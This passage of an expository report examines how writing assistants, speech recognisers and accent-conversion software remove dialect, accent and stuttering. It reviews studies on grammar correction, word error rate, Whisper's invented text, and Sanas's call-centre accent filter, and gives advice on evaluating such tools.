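| GPT-4o mini, asked to improve the grammar and fix errors | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to make the text natural and fluent | 28.7% |

The program's guessing accuracy fell by less than four percentage points after experts corrected the errors, but by 24 points after GPT-4o mini was asked to fix them. Most of the assistant's removals were therefore unnecessary for correct English. A different model, Qwen3.6-Plus, was worse at guessing overall, and its accuracy also fell, from 75.6% on the originals to 44.0% after GPT-4o mini had fixed the errors.

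One writer, whose first language was Hindi, wrote that every learner "searches the way how to learn english". An expert corrected this to "searches for the way to learn English". GPT-4o mini's version was "searches for ways to learn English", which is more fluent but changes more than the grammar required. The same writer often began sentences with "As we know", which is grammatical and fits habits that linguists have described in Indian English. The fluent version kept the phrase once and removed it elsewhere.

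Standard scores for meaning stayed high, at 0.92 for the version with errors fixed and 0.85 for the fluent version. A company that checked only those scores would have approved both.

A fall in these percentages is not necessarily harmful. Many learners would be delighted if nobody could guess their first language, and someone applying for a job abroad may have good reason to want that. Only the writers can say whether they wanted the signs of their first language removed, because the percentages measure just how much the assistant removes.

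Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, studied people who already write English well. They collected 1,200 abstracts of language technology papers, 150 from each of eight groups of writers. Two groups were American and British, and the other six had French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean as a first language. The group labels are good guesses based on the writers' names and workplaces.

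One of Utami and Sasano's two classifiers identified the group correctly for 72.8% of abstracts published up to 2015, 65.0% of those from 2016 to 2022, and 63.3% of those from 2023 to 2025. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and it came before ChatGPT. Utami and Sasano connect that drop with the better machine translation that arrived around 2016, though they acknowledge that research topics and much else changed then too. Assistants built on language models seem to have added to a trend that had already begun.

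The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the older abstracts. The share of British abstracts that the classifier labelled British fell from 56% to 11%, while the share of American abstracts it labelled American rose from 70% to 77%.

GPT-4o may turn British English into American English, but the classifier's results are weak evidence that it does. After rewriting, the classifier applied the American label so often that only a third of the abstracts it called American were. It may have defaulted to that label when it lacked other clues. Uluslu and colleagues saw GPT-4o guess Spanish when it was unsure, which nobody would take as evidence that paraphrasing makes English more Spanish. Counting particular features, such as "-our" spellings or "at the weekend", would be a better test than using a classifier's labels.

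Utami and Sasano used three prompts, one of which asked only for proofreading. They averaged the results across the three, so it is unclear from their figures whether a proofreading request alone would have removed the British features.

### When the writer accepts the change

An assistant can also change how people write by finishing their sentences. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Some people wrote without suggestions. For the others, GPT-4o suggested the next few words whenever they paused, and they could press Tab to accept them or keep typing.

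Indian participants who had suggestions wrote more like the Americans than Indian participants who wrote without them. Their content shifted towards Western topics, such as Western foods, and some described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. The paper opens with a cartoon of how this might happen, in which a man who means to name the Indian film star Shah Rukh Khan is offered Sylvester Stallone and accepts. The suggestions also increased the Americans' productivity more than the Indians'.

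People could see these suggestions, as they can with Gmail's suggested replies. Their writing still moved towards a norm they hadn't chosen, which suggests that showing people each change may not be enough to prevent such a shift.

A tool like this makes suggestions while the person is writing, so there is no earlier draft to compare with the final text. The auditor instead has to compare people who had suggestions with similar people who did not, as Agarwal and colleagues did. That takes more participants, because people differ from one another far more than a draft differs from its edited version. Only 24 of the Indian participants in their study wrote without AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

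### Dialect under a proofreading instruction

The most important test for constructions like "needs sorted" would be to give an assistant drafts written in a dialect, ask it only to proofread them, and count the dialect constructions it changes. Few tests of this kind have been published. The stories in *Voice Under Revision* were not chosen for dialect, and the essays that Uluslu and colleagues used were written by learners.

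*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether models prefer standard English and, despite its title, did not test correction either. Its researchers split tweets in African American Language into a beginning and an ending, and translated both parts into standard English with the help of another model. They then checked which version of the ending six openly available models preferred. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

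Across the whole collection, the standard endings were more predictable to all six models, even when the beginning was in African American Language. The results were less consistent when the researchers asked the models which ending fitted better. Phi-4 chose the standard ending 60% of the time after a beginning in African American Language. Gemma 3 chose the matching ending 63% of the time in one set of tweets but only 43% in another. The preference for standard English was strongest for constructions such as "ain't nobody" and weaker for habitual "be".

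The researchers also weakened the preference by computing the typical difference between a model's internal states when it processes African American Language and standard English, then adding some of that difference while the model ran. This raised the share of matching choices by 18 to 24 percentage points. Three native speakers, who didn't know which version was which, judged the adjusted model's endings a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original model's in 10%.

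These results come from testing what a model would write next, so they can't show how an assistant treats dialect when it proofreads. It may leave the dialect alone more often than the results suggest, because it also has the writer's draft to follow, or it may treat the request to proofread as a reason to remove the dialect.

Morag's employer could run the missing test itself, but it would need perhaps fifty real emails from staff who write as they speak, used with their permission. Standard English converted into a dialect by rules is a poor substitute for real emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* cites work in which models scored considerably lower on questions that people had rewritten in the dialect than on questions altered by rule, so artificial dialect can make a model look fairer than it is.

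A speaker of the dialect would mark each spelling or typing error and each dialect feature in the emails, and the company would then ask the assistant to correct only the errors. Suppose the emails contain 100 errors and 80 dialect features, and the assistant fixes 95 of the errors (95%) but also changes 60 of the dialect features (75%). Counting all 155 changes as corrections would make the assistant look like a thorough proofreader.

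## Checking what speech recognition leaves out

The usual accuracy score for speech recognition has a similar weakness. If a transcriber deletes Morag's stutter, its score can be very high or very low, depending on whether the transcript used for comparison includes the stutter.

### Word error rate, worked out twice

To score a recogniser, a tester compares its output with a transcript that a person has made, called the reference. A wrong word is a substitution, a missing word is a deletion and an extra word is an insertion. The word error rate is the total of all three divided by the length of the reference:

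word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

*What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) gives the example of someone who says "I I want to uhmm go". A verbatim reference transcript keeps all six words, and an intended one keeps only "I want to go".

| Output | Against the verbatim reference | Against the intended reference |
|---|---|---|
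| "I want to go" | 2 deletions / 6 words = 33% | 0 / 4 = 0% |
| "I I want to uhmm go" | 0 / 6 = 0% | 2 insertions / 4 words = 50% |

The same two words cost the faithful output 50% and the tidy one only 33%, because the intended reference is shorter.

Morag said at her meeting, "I d-d-don't think, um, I don't think that's right, maybe." That is 12 words if each stray "d" counts as one. The transcript, "I don't think that's right", leaves out seven of them, so its error rate is 58%. Six of the seven are disfluencies, and the other is "maybe", without which she sounds surer than she was. Against an intended reference, which drops the disfluencies but keeps "maybe", the error rate is one in six, or 17%. But if the person who wrote the reference also took "maybe" for a filler and left it out, the rate is 0%, and the test doesn't count the one deletion that changed her meaning.

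An average can also hide how the errors are spread. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error rate of 9% on an eleven-sentence dictation could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or ten correct sentences and one missing.

Published scores mix these problems together because collections of test recordings follow different transcription conventions. The guidelines for *VAANI* (2026), an Indian speech collection, require transcribers to write stutters as spoken, as in "I w-w-went t-t-to the mall". TED-LIUM, a collection of talks, keeps repetitions but drops fillers. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* measured the effect on Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser. Whisper's error rate on TED-LIUM was 5.7% against one reference transcript and 7.3% against another, although it lost the same share of the speakers' content in both cases.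 On AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, about 60% of its reported errors were differences of style. A gap between the error rates on two suppliers' websites may therefore reflect differences in how the test recordings were transcribed.

### Eleven systems, two rankings

Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki ran 11 openly available recognisers on 3,430 samples from interviews with people who stutter and scored every output against both references. These are the five that did best on intended transcripts.

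| System | Error rate, intended (rank) | Error rate, verbatim (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary | 13.9% (1st) | 22.0% (2nd) |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% (2nd) | 25.0% (3rd) |
| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.8% (3rd) | 28.3% (6th) |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | 25.6% (4th) | 25.5% (4th) |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% (5th) | 17.2% (1st) |

A speech clinic that chose Canary because it topped the intended ranking would get about five more errors per hundred words than with NVIDIA's CTC model. A company that chose the CTC model for dictation would get nearly twice as many errors as with Canary. Canary is still near the top of both rankings, and the weakest systems are weak on both, so the choice of reference matters most to a buyer comparing good systems.

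The study covers only English and one set of interviews, but it fills a gap. Among speech recognition papers at the main speech conferences from 2020 to 2025, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki found only one that scored systems against both kinds of transcript.

### Why some recognisers tidy speech

Canary and Whisper write a transcript one short piece at a time, predicting each piece from the recording and the text so far. Engineers call this autoregressive decoding, and the language model behind Morag's email assistant uses it too. "I I want" is rare in ordinary text, so when the sound is unclear, as it often is during a stutter, the earlier words bias the recogniser towards a more usual sentence.

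Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) systems rely more on the sound. The recogniser divides the audio into very short slices and estimates which piece of text belongs to each, independently of the others. It then merges neighbouring slices that have the same label, so a drawn-out "m" is written only once. A slice labelled "blank" between two real repetitions prevents them from being merged. Because the system gives little weight to earlier words, it usually keeps a clearly audible second "I".

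NVIDIA trained most of its models on the same collection of speech, so comparing them is fairer. Its CTC model did better on verbatim transcripts, and its Transducer, which also uses earlier words, did better on intended ones, so the design seems to matter as well as the data. But FastConformer is also a CTC system and did equally well on both, so a buyer can't predict from the design alone what a product will leave out.

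Tidying speech can also introduce errors that are hard to spot. When one speaker said "you're you're you're a bully", the speech recognition model Canary wrote "you're bullied", which turns the bully into the victim, and Whisper wrote "your your bullet". In another sample, "bur bureaucratic stuff" became "your bureaucratic self". Automatic scores for meaning can miss these errors. For example, BERTScore gave "you're bullied" 0.94 out of 1.

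### Words that nobody said

A recogniser that completes plausible sentences can also invent sentences that nobody said. Sridhar and Wu (2025), who both stutter, tested two versions of Whisper in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, using 2,621 three-second clips from podcasts with people who stutter. To find invented text, they ran each clip twice, flagged outputs that differed sharply or contained many extra words, and checked the flagged ones by hand.

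| Type of clip | Invented text, Whisper large-v2 | Invented text, Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Stuttered | 14% | 2.9% |
| With repeated sounds | 22.6% | 6.9% |

Some of the invented text was insulting. Version 2 turned a repeated "a" into "Woof, woof, woof", and version 3 turned a stuttered "earth" into a string of "oink"s. Version 2 often added stock phrases such as "Thank you", which a reader might recognise as stray text. Version 3 more often added a word or two to finish a sentence, which is much easier to miss.

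Version 3 also kept less of the stutter than version 2, writing "so just" where version 2 wrote "So, j-j-j-j-j-just". It was more accurate overall but worse at transcribing repeated words verbatim. Sridhar and Wu consider this loss a step backwards, because verbatim transcripts give people who stutter a say in how their speech appears. Someone dictating a text message might be glad to have the repetitions removed, though.

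The rates probably overstate what happens in a long recording. A three-second clip gives a recogniser little context, and both versions got about 23% of words wrong even in fluent clips. Version 3 also dates from 2023, so the figures are a reason to test a current product for invented words, but they don't show how many it will produce.

### What people who stutter say they want

*Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) describes the "default erasure" of stuttering by speech recognisers, which usually learn from transcripts without disfluencies. The phrase fits the wider critique of treating disability as something to cure, and implies that people who stutter lose something when a transcript omits their stutter.

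*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 40 people who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists. The people who stutter generally rated transcripts of what they meant to say as more useful than verbatim ones. The pathologists preferred verbatim transcripts, which they need for assessing stuttering, keeping records and planning therapy.

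For *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), Lea, Huang and colleagues at Apple surveyed 61 people who stutter. One respondent complained that in dictated texts "all my disfluencies are written down", so the message made no sense and had to be typed instead. The researchers then built a step that deleted repeated words after recognition. They counted it as an improvement, and it would have helped this respondent.

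It is therefore hard to argue that removing disfluencies in itself wrongs people who stutter. The charge of erasure is stronger against removing them by default. The survey measured how useful people would find each kind of transcript. People who find a clean transcript more useful may still object to getting one without being told, or to having no way to recover what they said.

Tang, Li and Wu reviewed transcripts with four people who stutter, who also wanted both kinds of transcript. They cared mostly about content when giving voice commands, texting, or talking to friends and family, but saw more value in a verbatim version for people who didn't know about stuttering. For *STEAMROLLER* (2026), a system that repairs stuttered speech, researchers interviewed 16 people who stutter. Two-thirds stressed the need for instant repair in formal settings such as presentations and interviews, and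 a third wanted to compare the original with the repaired version.

None of these samples can show what most people who stutter want. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues found their respondents through clinicians' networks and local communities, which may have missed people who avoid therapy. Most respondents rated their stutter as mild to moderate, and about 42% didn't use voice-based AI tools at all. The paper gives no figures for how strongly the group preferred intended transcripts. Tang, Li and Wu's sample may be biased in the opposite direction, since all four participants had donated recordings to make speech technology work better for people who stutter.

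Researchers often don't say whether they want speech recognition to transcribe stutters or only the words the speaker intended. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech. About 59% of those on speech recognition aimed to transcribe only the intended words, but the reviewers often had to infer the aim from the labels in the data. Fewer than 20% of all the papers reported working with people who stutter or with clinicians.

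### Learners who pause and repeat themselves

People speaking a second language also say "um", repeat words and restart sentences, usually because they are planning what to say. A teacher may need to see this to judge their fluency. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, had five systems transcribe 22 learners telling a story about two people who mix up their suitcases. The figures below come from runs in which McGuire asked every system to keep these disfluencies.

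| System | Fillers written (157 spoken) | Repetitions kept (40 spoken) |
|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 155 | 9 |
| RevAI | 152 | 32 |
| Speechmatics | 132 | 26 |
| Deepgram | 112 | 31 |
| Whisper | 64 | 25 |

AssemblyAI's "disfluencies" setting kept nearly all the fillers but fewer than a quarter of the repetitions. A teacher who tested it only on "um" would conclude that it worked. The filler counts are also slightly too high, because they include some fillers that the learners never said. In both AssemblyAI and Deepgram, the option to keep fillers was off by default.

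Whisper has no such setting, so McGuire gave it a written prompt instead. The prompt "Include filler words um uh" led Whisper to end one learner's story with an invented farewell to video viewers. A prompt that listed some words from the story before "um uh" worked best, but Whisper still transcribed only 41% of the fillers. These systems date from 2022 to 2024 and their suppliers may have improved them since, but the test is easy to repeat.

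### Letting the user choose

A prompt is an unreliable way to choose a transcription style if the recogniser wasn't trained to distinguish between styles. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* trained Whisper on mixtures of verbatim transcripts and intended transcripts, which omit disfluencies. When between 15% and 85% of the transcripts were verbatim, the model sometimes included disfluencies and sometimes omitted them, and the user couldn't control which.

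The researchers then used recordings that had both verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts, and put a marker in front of each training transcript to show its style. With markers, the F1 score for disfluencies stayed at about 80% whatever the proportion of verbatim transcripts. Without markers, it was 2% when only 10% of the transcripts were verbatim.

In another test, they used English recordings to train only the markers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The F1 score for German disfluencies rose from 10% to 79%. Whisper could evidently already detect German hesitations and needed only a signal to write them down. This suggests that a supplier could offer both styles with far less new data than one might expect.

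Gemini and ElevenLabs are designed to transcribe every word by default, and each has a setting that removes disfluencies. In October and November 2026, Mansoor and colleagues, who work for a dictation company, tested recognisers on 106 messages that one person read aloud. They scored each output against both the script, which is what the reader meant to send, and a record of what the reader said, including slips. These are the error rates for the messages recorded in a quiet room.

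| System and setting | Against the script | Against what the reader said |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, default | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini, clean-up on | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| ElevenLabs, default | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| ElevenLabs, clean-up on | 5.1% | 4.5% |

As one might expect, clean-up brought Gemini's output closer to the script and seemed to move it slightly further from the speech, though the second difference is small enough to be chance. More surprisingly, ElevenLabs's output was closer to what the reader said with clean-up on. Its default setting had added many words that the reader never said. A setting meant to transcribe every word may therefore be less faithful than one meant to tidy up, at least for one person reading from a script. The study doesn't show how either setting treats a stutter.

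### Where a cleaned transcript can hurt

In clinical records, disfluencies can be the information the reader needs. If a patient repeats sounds twelve times and the transcript shows three, a therapist may underestimate the stutter or think treatment is working. Patterns of disfluency can also help doctors diagnose neurological disorders. Disfluencies can be left out of a doctor's dictated notes, since nobody is assessing how she speaks and clean text is easier to read. A hospital may therefore need one transcription setting for the doctor and another for the patient.

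None of these studies tested transcripts of testimony, where the changes they describe could matter a great deal. Under *VAANI*'s guidelines, transcribers should keep the sentence "I was in my office, no sorry, home". An intended transcript might read "I was home", but a lawyer would want to know that the witness first said "in my office". Morag's company has the same problem when a caller corrects the date of an accident.

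Verbatim transcripts can also mislead, because a reader who hasn't been told that a witness stutters may take her repetitions and long pauses for evasion. The court should note the stutter in the record, if she agrees, and keep the audio, since a transcript can't show whether she paused because of the stutter or to think.

Tatianna, one of the people Tang, Li and Wu interviewed, recalled a job interview in which someone mistook her stutter for a lack of competence. She wished she had an accurate record of the interview as evidence for her case. A transcript that left out the stutter would have shown fluent answers and made her complaint harder to explain. Another applicant might prefer that transcript, especially if the person deciding will only read it, so an employer can't know which kind an applicant wants without asking.

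### What to check before buying a transcriber

The first thing to ask a supplier is which kind of reference transcript it used to measure accuracy, and what the figure is against the other kind. If the supplier doesn't know, its accuracy figure is little help in predicting how the product will handle Morag's speech.

The next step is to find out what each setting removes and whether it is on by default. Fillers, repeated words, repeated sounds, self-corrections and hedges such as "maybe" need separate tests, as AssemblyAI's results show.

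The next step is to test the product on recordings of the people who will use it, with their permission, including people who stutter and second-language speakers. Someone has to write both references, and the speakers should check them. When Tang, Li and Wu showed people transcripts of their own speech, two speakers found small "uh"s and "um"s that the annotators had missed. Even after such checks, a verbatim reference depends partly on judgement. Annotators who knew stuttering well disagreed about how many times a speaker had repeated a sound and whether a brief pause was a block.

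An evaluation of speech recognition should report errors by type and by speaker. Transcribing each recording twice and comparing the results, as Sridhar and Wu did, will catch some invented text. Somebody should also read the transcripts for lost hedges, changed names and missing uses of "not", because each of these adds only one word to the error count.

The test should cover the whole system, since words can disappear before they reach the recogniser. Many apps use a speech detector to discard silence. When Mansoor and colleagues put one in front of Whisper, the error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. They didn't test stuttering, but a silent block could cause similar detector errors. In the survey by Lea and colleagues, 41% of people who stutter said voice assistants "always" or "often" cut them off, and most of those who had been cut off blamed a pause or block. Adjusting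 the part that decides when someone has finished speaking reduced cut-offs by 79%.

The last thing to check is whether the product can keep both a verbatim transcript and an intended one, which leaves out the stutters. Tang, Li and Wu's annotators put repeated sounds in brackets and label each stutter by type. Deleting the brackets and everything in them gives the intended transcript, and deleting only the symbols gives the verbatim one. If Morag's company stored its minutes this way, she could choose the intended version for the team and still have the verbatim one if she needed it.

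## Judging software that changes accents and stutters in live speech

Morag could choose between two versions of a transcript after a meeting, but callers hear her filtered voice and answer it straight away.

The filter uses accent conversion, which changes a speaker's pronunciation towards another accent, often during a live call. An accent consists of speech sounds (phonemes), stress, rhythm and intonation (the rise and fall of pitch). Developers try to change some of these while keeping the speaker's timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognizable.

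### How a converter learns an accent

An accent converter learns from pairs of recordings. Ideally, each pair would have one person saying the same sentence at the same pace in two accents. Hardly anyone can do that, so developers make the second recording artificially.

*PHONOS* (Quamer, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) starts with about 250 hours of Indian-accented English from 25 speakers. The researchers used text-to-speech to generate the same sentences in a General American accent, matched each one to the Indian speaker's timing, including pauses, and then gave it a copy of that speaker's voice. Engineers call the result a "golden speaker". It sounds roughly like the original person speaking at their own pace with American vowels and consonants. The researchers wanted to protect privacy, because an accent can reveal where an anonymous speaker comes from. They stress that General American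 is itself an accent, and that they chose it as the target.

In the simplest design for live calls, a speech recogniser transcribes the speaker's words and a synthetic voice reads them out in the new accent. Anything the transcript leaves out, such as a doubtful tone, is lost unless another component copies it. If the recogniser gets a word wrong, the caller hears the wrong word pronounced clearly.

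Other systems work with phonemes, which keeps more of the original speech. *Improving Accent Conversion with Reference Encoder and End-To-End Text-To-Speech* (2020) combined synthetic native speech with phonetic posteriorgrams, which give the probability of each phoneme in each short slice of sound. *Streaming Non-Autoregressive Model for Accent Conversion and Pronunciation Improvement* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for live speech. Its encoder, trained on recordings labelled with phonemes, turns incoming audio into numbers that describe sounds and pitch. A second component adjusts these numbers towards native pronunciation, and a third turns them back into sound, using another set of numbers that describes the speaker's voice.

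Once it is running, PHONOS converts speech directly to speech without text or phoneme labels. Its encoder replaces the sound fifty times a second with one of 200 codes, each standing for a group of similar sounds. A translator swaps codes typical of Indian English for codes typical of General American, and a decoder turns the new codes into audio in the speaker's voice.

Both live systems keep the speaker's timing, and neither tries to change her intonation, so they mainly change the phonemes. Someone who stresses the first syllable of "develop" will probably still stress it, but with more American vowels. Nguyen and colleagues found that the preserved intonation sometimes revealed the original accent. *Accent Normalization Using Self-Supervised Discrete Tokens with Non-Parallel Data* (2025) describes a system that also adjusts rhythm, which makes the conversion more complete but moves it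 further from how the person spoke.

PHONOS preserves even timbre only approximately. On a scale where 1 means an identical voice, speech scored 0.86 against the original after passing through the system's encoder and decoder with no change of accent, and 0.72 when the accent was changed.

### Wrong words and late words

Quamer and colleagues tested PHONOS on 400 sentences from four Indian speakers. One program judged whether each recording had a native accent, and a small version of Whisper transcribed it.

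| Recording | Judged to have a native accent | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Indian English | 13.5% | 11% |
| Encoded and decoded, accent unchanged | 57.5% | 35% |
| Full PHONOS conversion | 97.0% | 24% |
| Golden speaker | 99.2% | 9% |

The second row shows that the damage happened in the encoder, before anyone had asked for a change of accent. The encoder had learned mostly from native speech and seems to have forced unfamiliar sounds into the nearest native category. The translator then repaired some of the damage. The converter more than doubled the errors, even without a transcription step in which it could get words wrong.

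*Accent Normalization Using Self-Supervised Discrete Tokens with Non-Parallel Data* also reports more errors after conversion, with weaker results for Hindi accents. It suggests that the codes probably capture retroflex consonants poorly. Speakers make these consonants by curling the tongue back, and they are common in Indian languages. *TokAN* (2026) points out that artificial training recordings can also cause problems, because a converter can learn the faults of the voice cloning along with the accent.

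Nguyen and colleagues' system did better, cutting the error rate from 18.3% to 14.1%. But they had chosen test sentences because a recogniser handled them poorly, which left plenty of room for improvement. Conversion may well help most when speech is hard to follow and do harm when listeners could already follow it well enough.

The errors counted in both studies were a speech recogniser's. Twenty people rated PHONOS's output for accent and sound quality, and ten rated Nguyen and colleagues' output for accent and likeness, but nobody measured how many words these listeners understood. Automatic quality scores can't replace that measurement. One scoring program rated Nguyen and colleagues' converted speech above the real recordings, probably because it was trained mostly on speakers without a foreign accent.

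Converters add delay because they need to hear a little of what comes next before they can correct a sound. PHONOS spends 80 milliseconds collecting audio, looks 120 milliseconds ahead and takes about 41 more to calculate, for a total of about 241 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor without a graphics card, the total is 370 milliseconds. Nguyen and colleagues' system takes 0.8 seconds, long enough for a caller to start talking over the agent. In a version that couldn't look ahead while correcting and rebuilding the sound, errors rose to 33.5%, and listeners thought the speech sounded hardly more native than the original. A supplier that promises no delay should explain how its system corrects speech well without hearing what comes next.

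### Sanas and Teleperformance

Sanas, a Californian company founded in 2020, makes the best-known commercial product. Its backers include call-centre operators. Alorica invested in 2022 and again in a $65 million funding round in 2025 (Alorica, 2025). In February 2025 Teleperformance (2025), the world's largest call-centre operator, announced a stake of about $13 million and an exclusive deal to resell the software to many large companies. It also agreed to help train the model on its staff's speech in India, the Philippines, Latin America, Africa and elsewhere in Asia. The announcement describes softening accents "to more closely align with clear spoken English", which assumes that the staff's own English isn't clear.

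By the following month Teleperformance was installing the software across its Indian centres, according to Floyd March's *Teleperformance Uses AI to Neutralize Indian Call Center Agent Accents* (2025). The company employs more than 90,000 people in India, and IBTimes UK's *Teleperformance uses AI to 'Neutralise' Indian Accents to Help Reduce Miscommunication* lists the NHS, Vodafone and eBay among its British clients. It is unclear whether their callers hear converted voices, because Teleperformance had not disclosed which clients used the software, according to heise online's *AI helps call center employees to speak without an accent*. Sanas says Samsung requested more licences.

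Sanas claims on its website that its software raised customer satisfaction at Teleperformance by 22%, cut the time spent on each call by 37.5% and resolved 14% more problems on the first attempt. It doesn't explain how these results were measured. Teleperformance was also using Sanas's noise cancellation, so some or all of the improvement could come from removing office chatter. *A new voice morphing application*, a March 2025 post on the linguists' blog Language Log, describes an unsuccessful search for a credible outside evaluation.

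Periatt (2026) says in *What Agents Actually Think About Accent Translation Technology*, an article for Sanas, that workers can turn the conversion on or off themselves, and that 97% leave it on when it is optional. Periatt doesn't give the number of workers or how many workplaces make it optional. Some workers' pay depends on customer satisfaction scores, so the figure doesn't show whether they leave the software on because they like it, because they need the money, or because a manager expects it.

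Periatt also mentions that agents don't hear the converted voice. This spares them a distraction, but an agent whose "fifteen" comes out as "fifty" can't hear the mistake. If the caller asks her to repeat it, she will naturally blame her accent or the line.

Sanas has kept expanding. It opened its platform to developers and small businesses in June, and in August it recruited Jack Madrid, head of the Philippine industry association, to lead its growth in the country (Sanas, 2026).

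### What accent training asked of workers

Call centres were changing workers' accents long before they had software to do it. Workers in India and the Philippines often take "accent neutralisation" courses and adopt American names and turns of phrase, partly to avoid abuse from customers, according to the UCLA Initiative to Study Hate. For his book *Neutral Accent* (2015), the sociologist A. Aneesh interviewed call-centre workers in Gurgaon, near Delhi, and took a job in a call centre there. The workers had to speak in an accent that didn't reveal where they came from, learn foreign manners and work through the night to suit customers abroad.

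Periatt argues that accent training is far more invasive than a filter, because it makes people memorise pronunciations and suppress their own habits for a whole shift. This is a strong argument, as monitoring every vowel while looking up someone's bill must be exhausting, and a filter lets the agent talk as she does at home.

Accent training, though, gives the worker a skill she keeps. She can hear the accent she is producing, drop it when a caller turns out to be from Mumbai, and use it in a better job. Delpit gave the same reason for teaching the standard variety. The filter belongs to the employer, and an agent who resigns after five years of using it has had no practice in the accent her callers heard.

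### The case for conversion, and whose problem it solves

Sanas begins its case for the software with the abuse that agents receive from customers. Jay, an agent in the Philippines whom Periatt quotes, felt useless when customers demanded an American. Nukholu, in India, says that with the software "you don't have to be scared on calls". A seller of the software chose these quotations, but the experience they describe is plausible.

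The second argument is that the software helps people get and keep jobs. Sanas claims that it made hiring easier in Latin America and that Cricket Wireless, an American phone company, reconsidered its reluctance to send work abroad. If so, people got jobs they would have been denied because of their accents. Periatt adds that Trajector, a firm with a Philippine operation, loses only 0.8% of its staff a month, against an industry norm of 5–10%. But Trajector also recruits in rural areas, where other jobs may be scarce.

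The number of call center jobs is now less certain. In October 2026, Sanas launched a product in which AI conducts the calls. One person can supervise up to four calls at once and step in when necessary, according to *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers* (Foroudian, 2026). Call centers that use this product may need fewer agents, including those who were hired with help from Sanas's accent filter.

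Critics object that the worker has to change instead of the customer. In remarks to The Times that Language Log reproduces, Akhilesh Agarwal, who spent two years in a Bangalore call centre, said that "neutralisation" just means preferring an American or British accent to an Indian one. He doubted that anyone would neutralise a Scottish accent. Morag's fictional employer does, but his suspicion is fair, because the accents that companies pay to remove are mostly those of people with less power. Language Log's view is that such a system is meant to fool its users rather than degrade employees, though it probably does both.

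One of the blog's readers asked why anyone should find this dehumanising when people welcome live interpreting between languages. Part of the answer is that interpreting normally lets both sides speak as they like and be understood, whereas here only the agent's speech changes. *AccentCanvas* (2026) presents a single model that converts speech both towards and away from native accents, although it made many more errors than rival systems when converting away from them. Sharath Keshava Narayana, Sanas's chief executive, told Contact Center Pipeline (2026) that the technology could "theoretically" work on customers' speech too.

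Narayana accepts that accent conversion "isn't a cure for bias". He argues that customers react less to an accent than to the effort of understanding it. An experiment in Harvard Business Review (2026) partly supports him, since listeners had to work harder to follow accented speech. But they also found the speaker less warm and trustworthy, so effort and prejudice may be hard to separate in practice. Rubin found that listeners hear an accent because of a face, an effect that the sound can't explain.

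If listening effort is the main problem, there are simpler alternatives to accent conversion. Narayana himself recommends starting with clean audio, reliable equipment and coaching on pace. ASU News' *Why the voice behind the message changes how we perceive it* (2026) suggests subtitling recorded talks and telling listeners about the bias, which can gradually change their behavior.

Better evidence from workers would help settle how much they gain from the software. The UCLA project includes interviews with workers and developers. Until independent researchers publish such interviews, the debate rests largely on testimonials that Sanas selected and on a few critics, only some of whom have worked in a call centre.

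### When the listener is an AI model

AI can be biased against accents, just as human listeners can. Some companies use AI to transcribe job interviews and score applicants on clarity, keywords or sentiment, and schools use it for oral reading tests, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). A November 2026 University of Washington study found that AI models scored identical answers lower when the speaker had certain accents.

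Other research suggests that the bias varies widely with the task. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' responses changed with the speaker's accent. On recordings of 24 people, its bias score averaged 8.25 when the models gave advice but only 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found models about equally polite to everyone, but not always equally helpful. In one model, replies to speakers with a Southern British accent scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness than replies to Eastern Europeans. In another, the largest gap was 0.14. When the judge picked the best and worst replies from a set instead of scoring each one, the results for no accent differed significantly from those for mainstream American English. An employer should therefore test its own model on the task it uses the model for.

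An applicant could run her answers through a converter first. This would help only if the bias lowered her score more than the converter's mistakes did. A system like PHONOS, which doubled a recogniser's errors, might turn a good answer into a muddled one and lower her score for clarity.

Even a perfect accent converter would not change the scoring model. Applicants without the software would still lose marks, and the employer would receive fewer of the complaints that might lead it to investigate. A company can argue that it has no control over how a human caller reacts to an accent, but it can test a scoring model before anyone applies by playing it the same answers in several accents, and refuse to use it if the scores differ. Using a converter is therefore reasonable for an individual applicant, but relying on converters is a poor policy for the employer.

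### Turning stuttered speech into fluent audio

A stutter is harder to convert than an accent, because the software has to identify which sounds to remove as well as how the rest should sound. It also can't detect a word before the speaker says it. If Morag says "d-d-d-don't", a live system can hide the repeated sounds, but the caller still has to wait for "don't" and may hear silence in the meantime.

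*STEAMROLLER* uses Whisper to transcribe the speech, and three copies of the language model GPT-4o each propose a corrected version of the transcript. A fourth copy either accepts one or returns them with comments, for up to three rounds. A voice-cloning program then reads the result aloud in an imitation of the speaker's voice.

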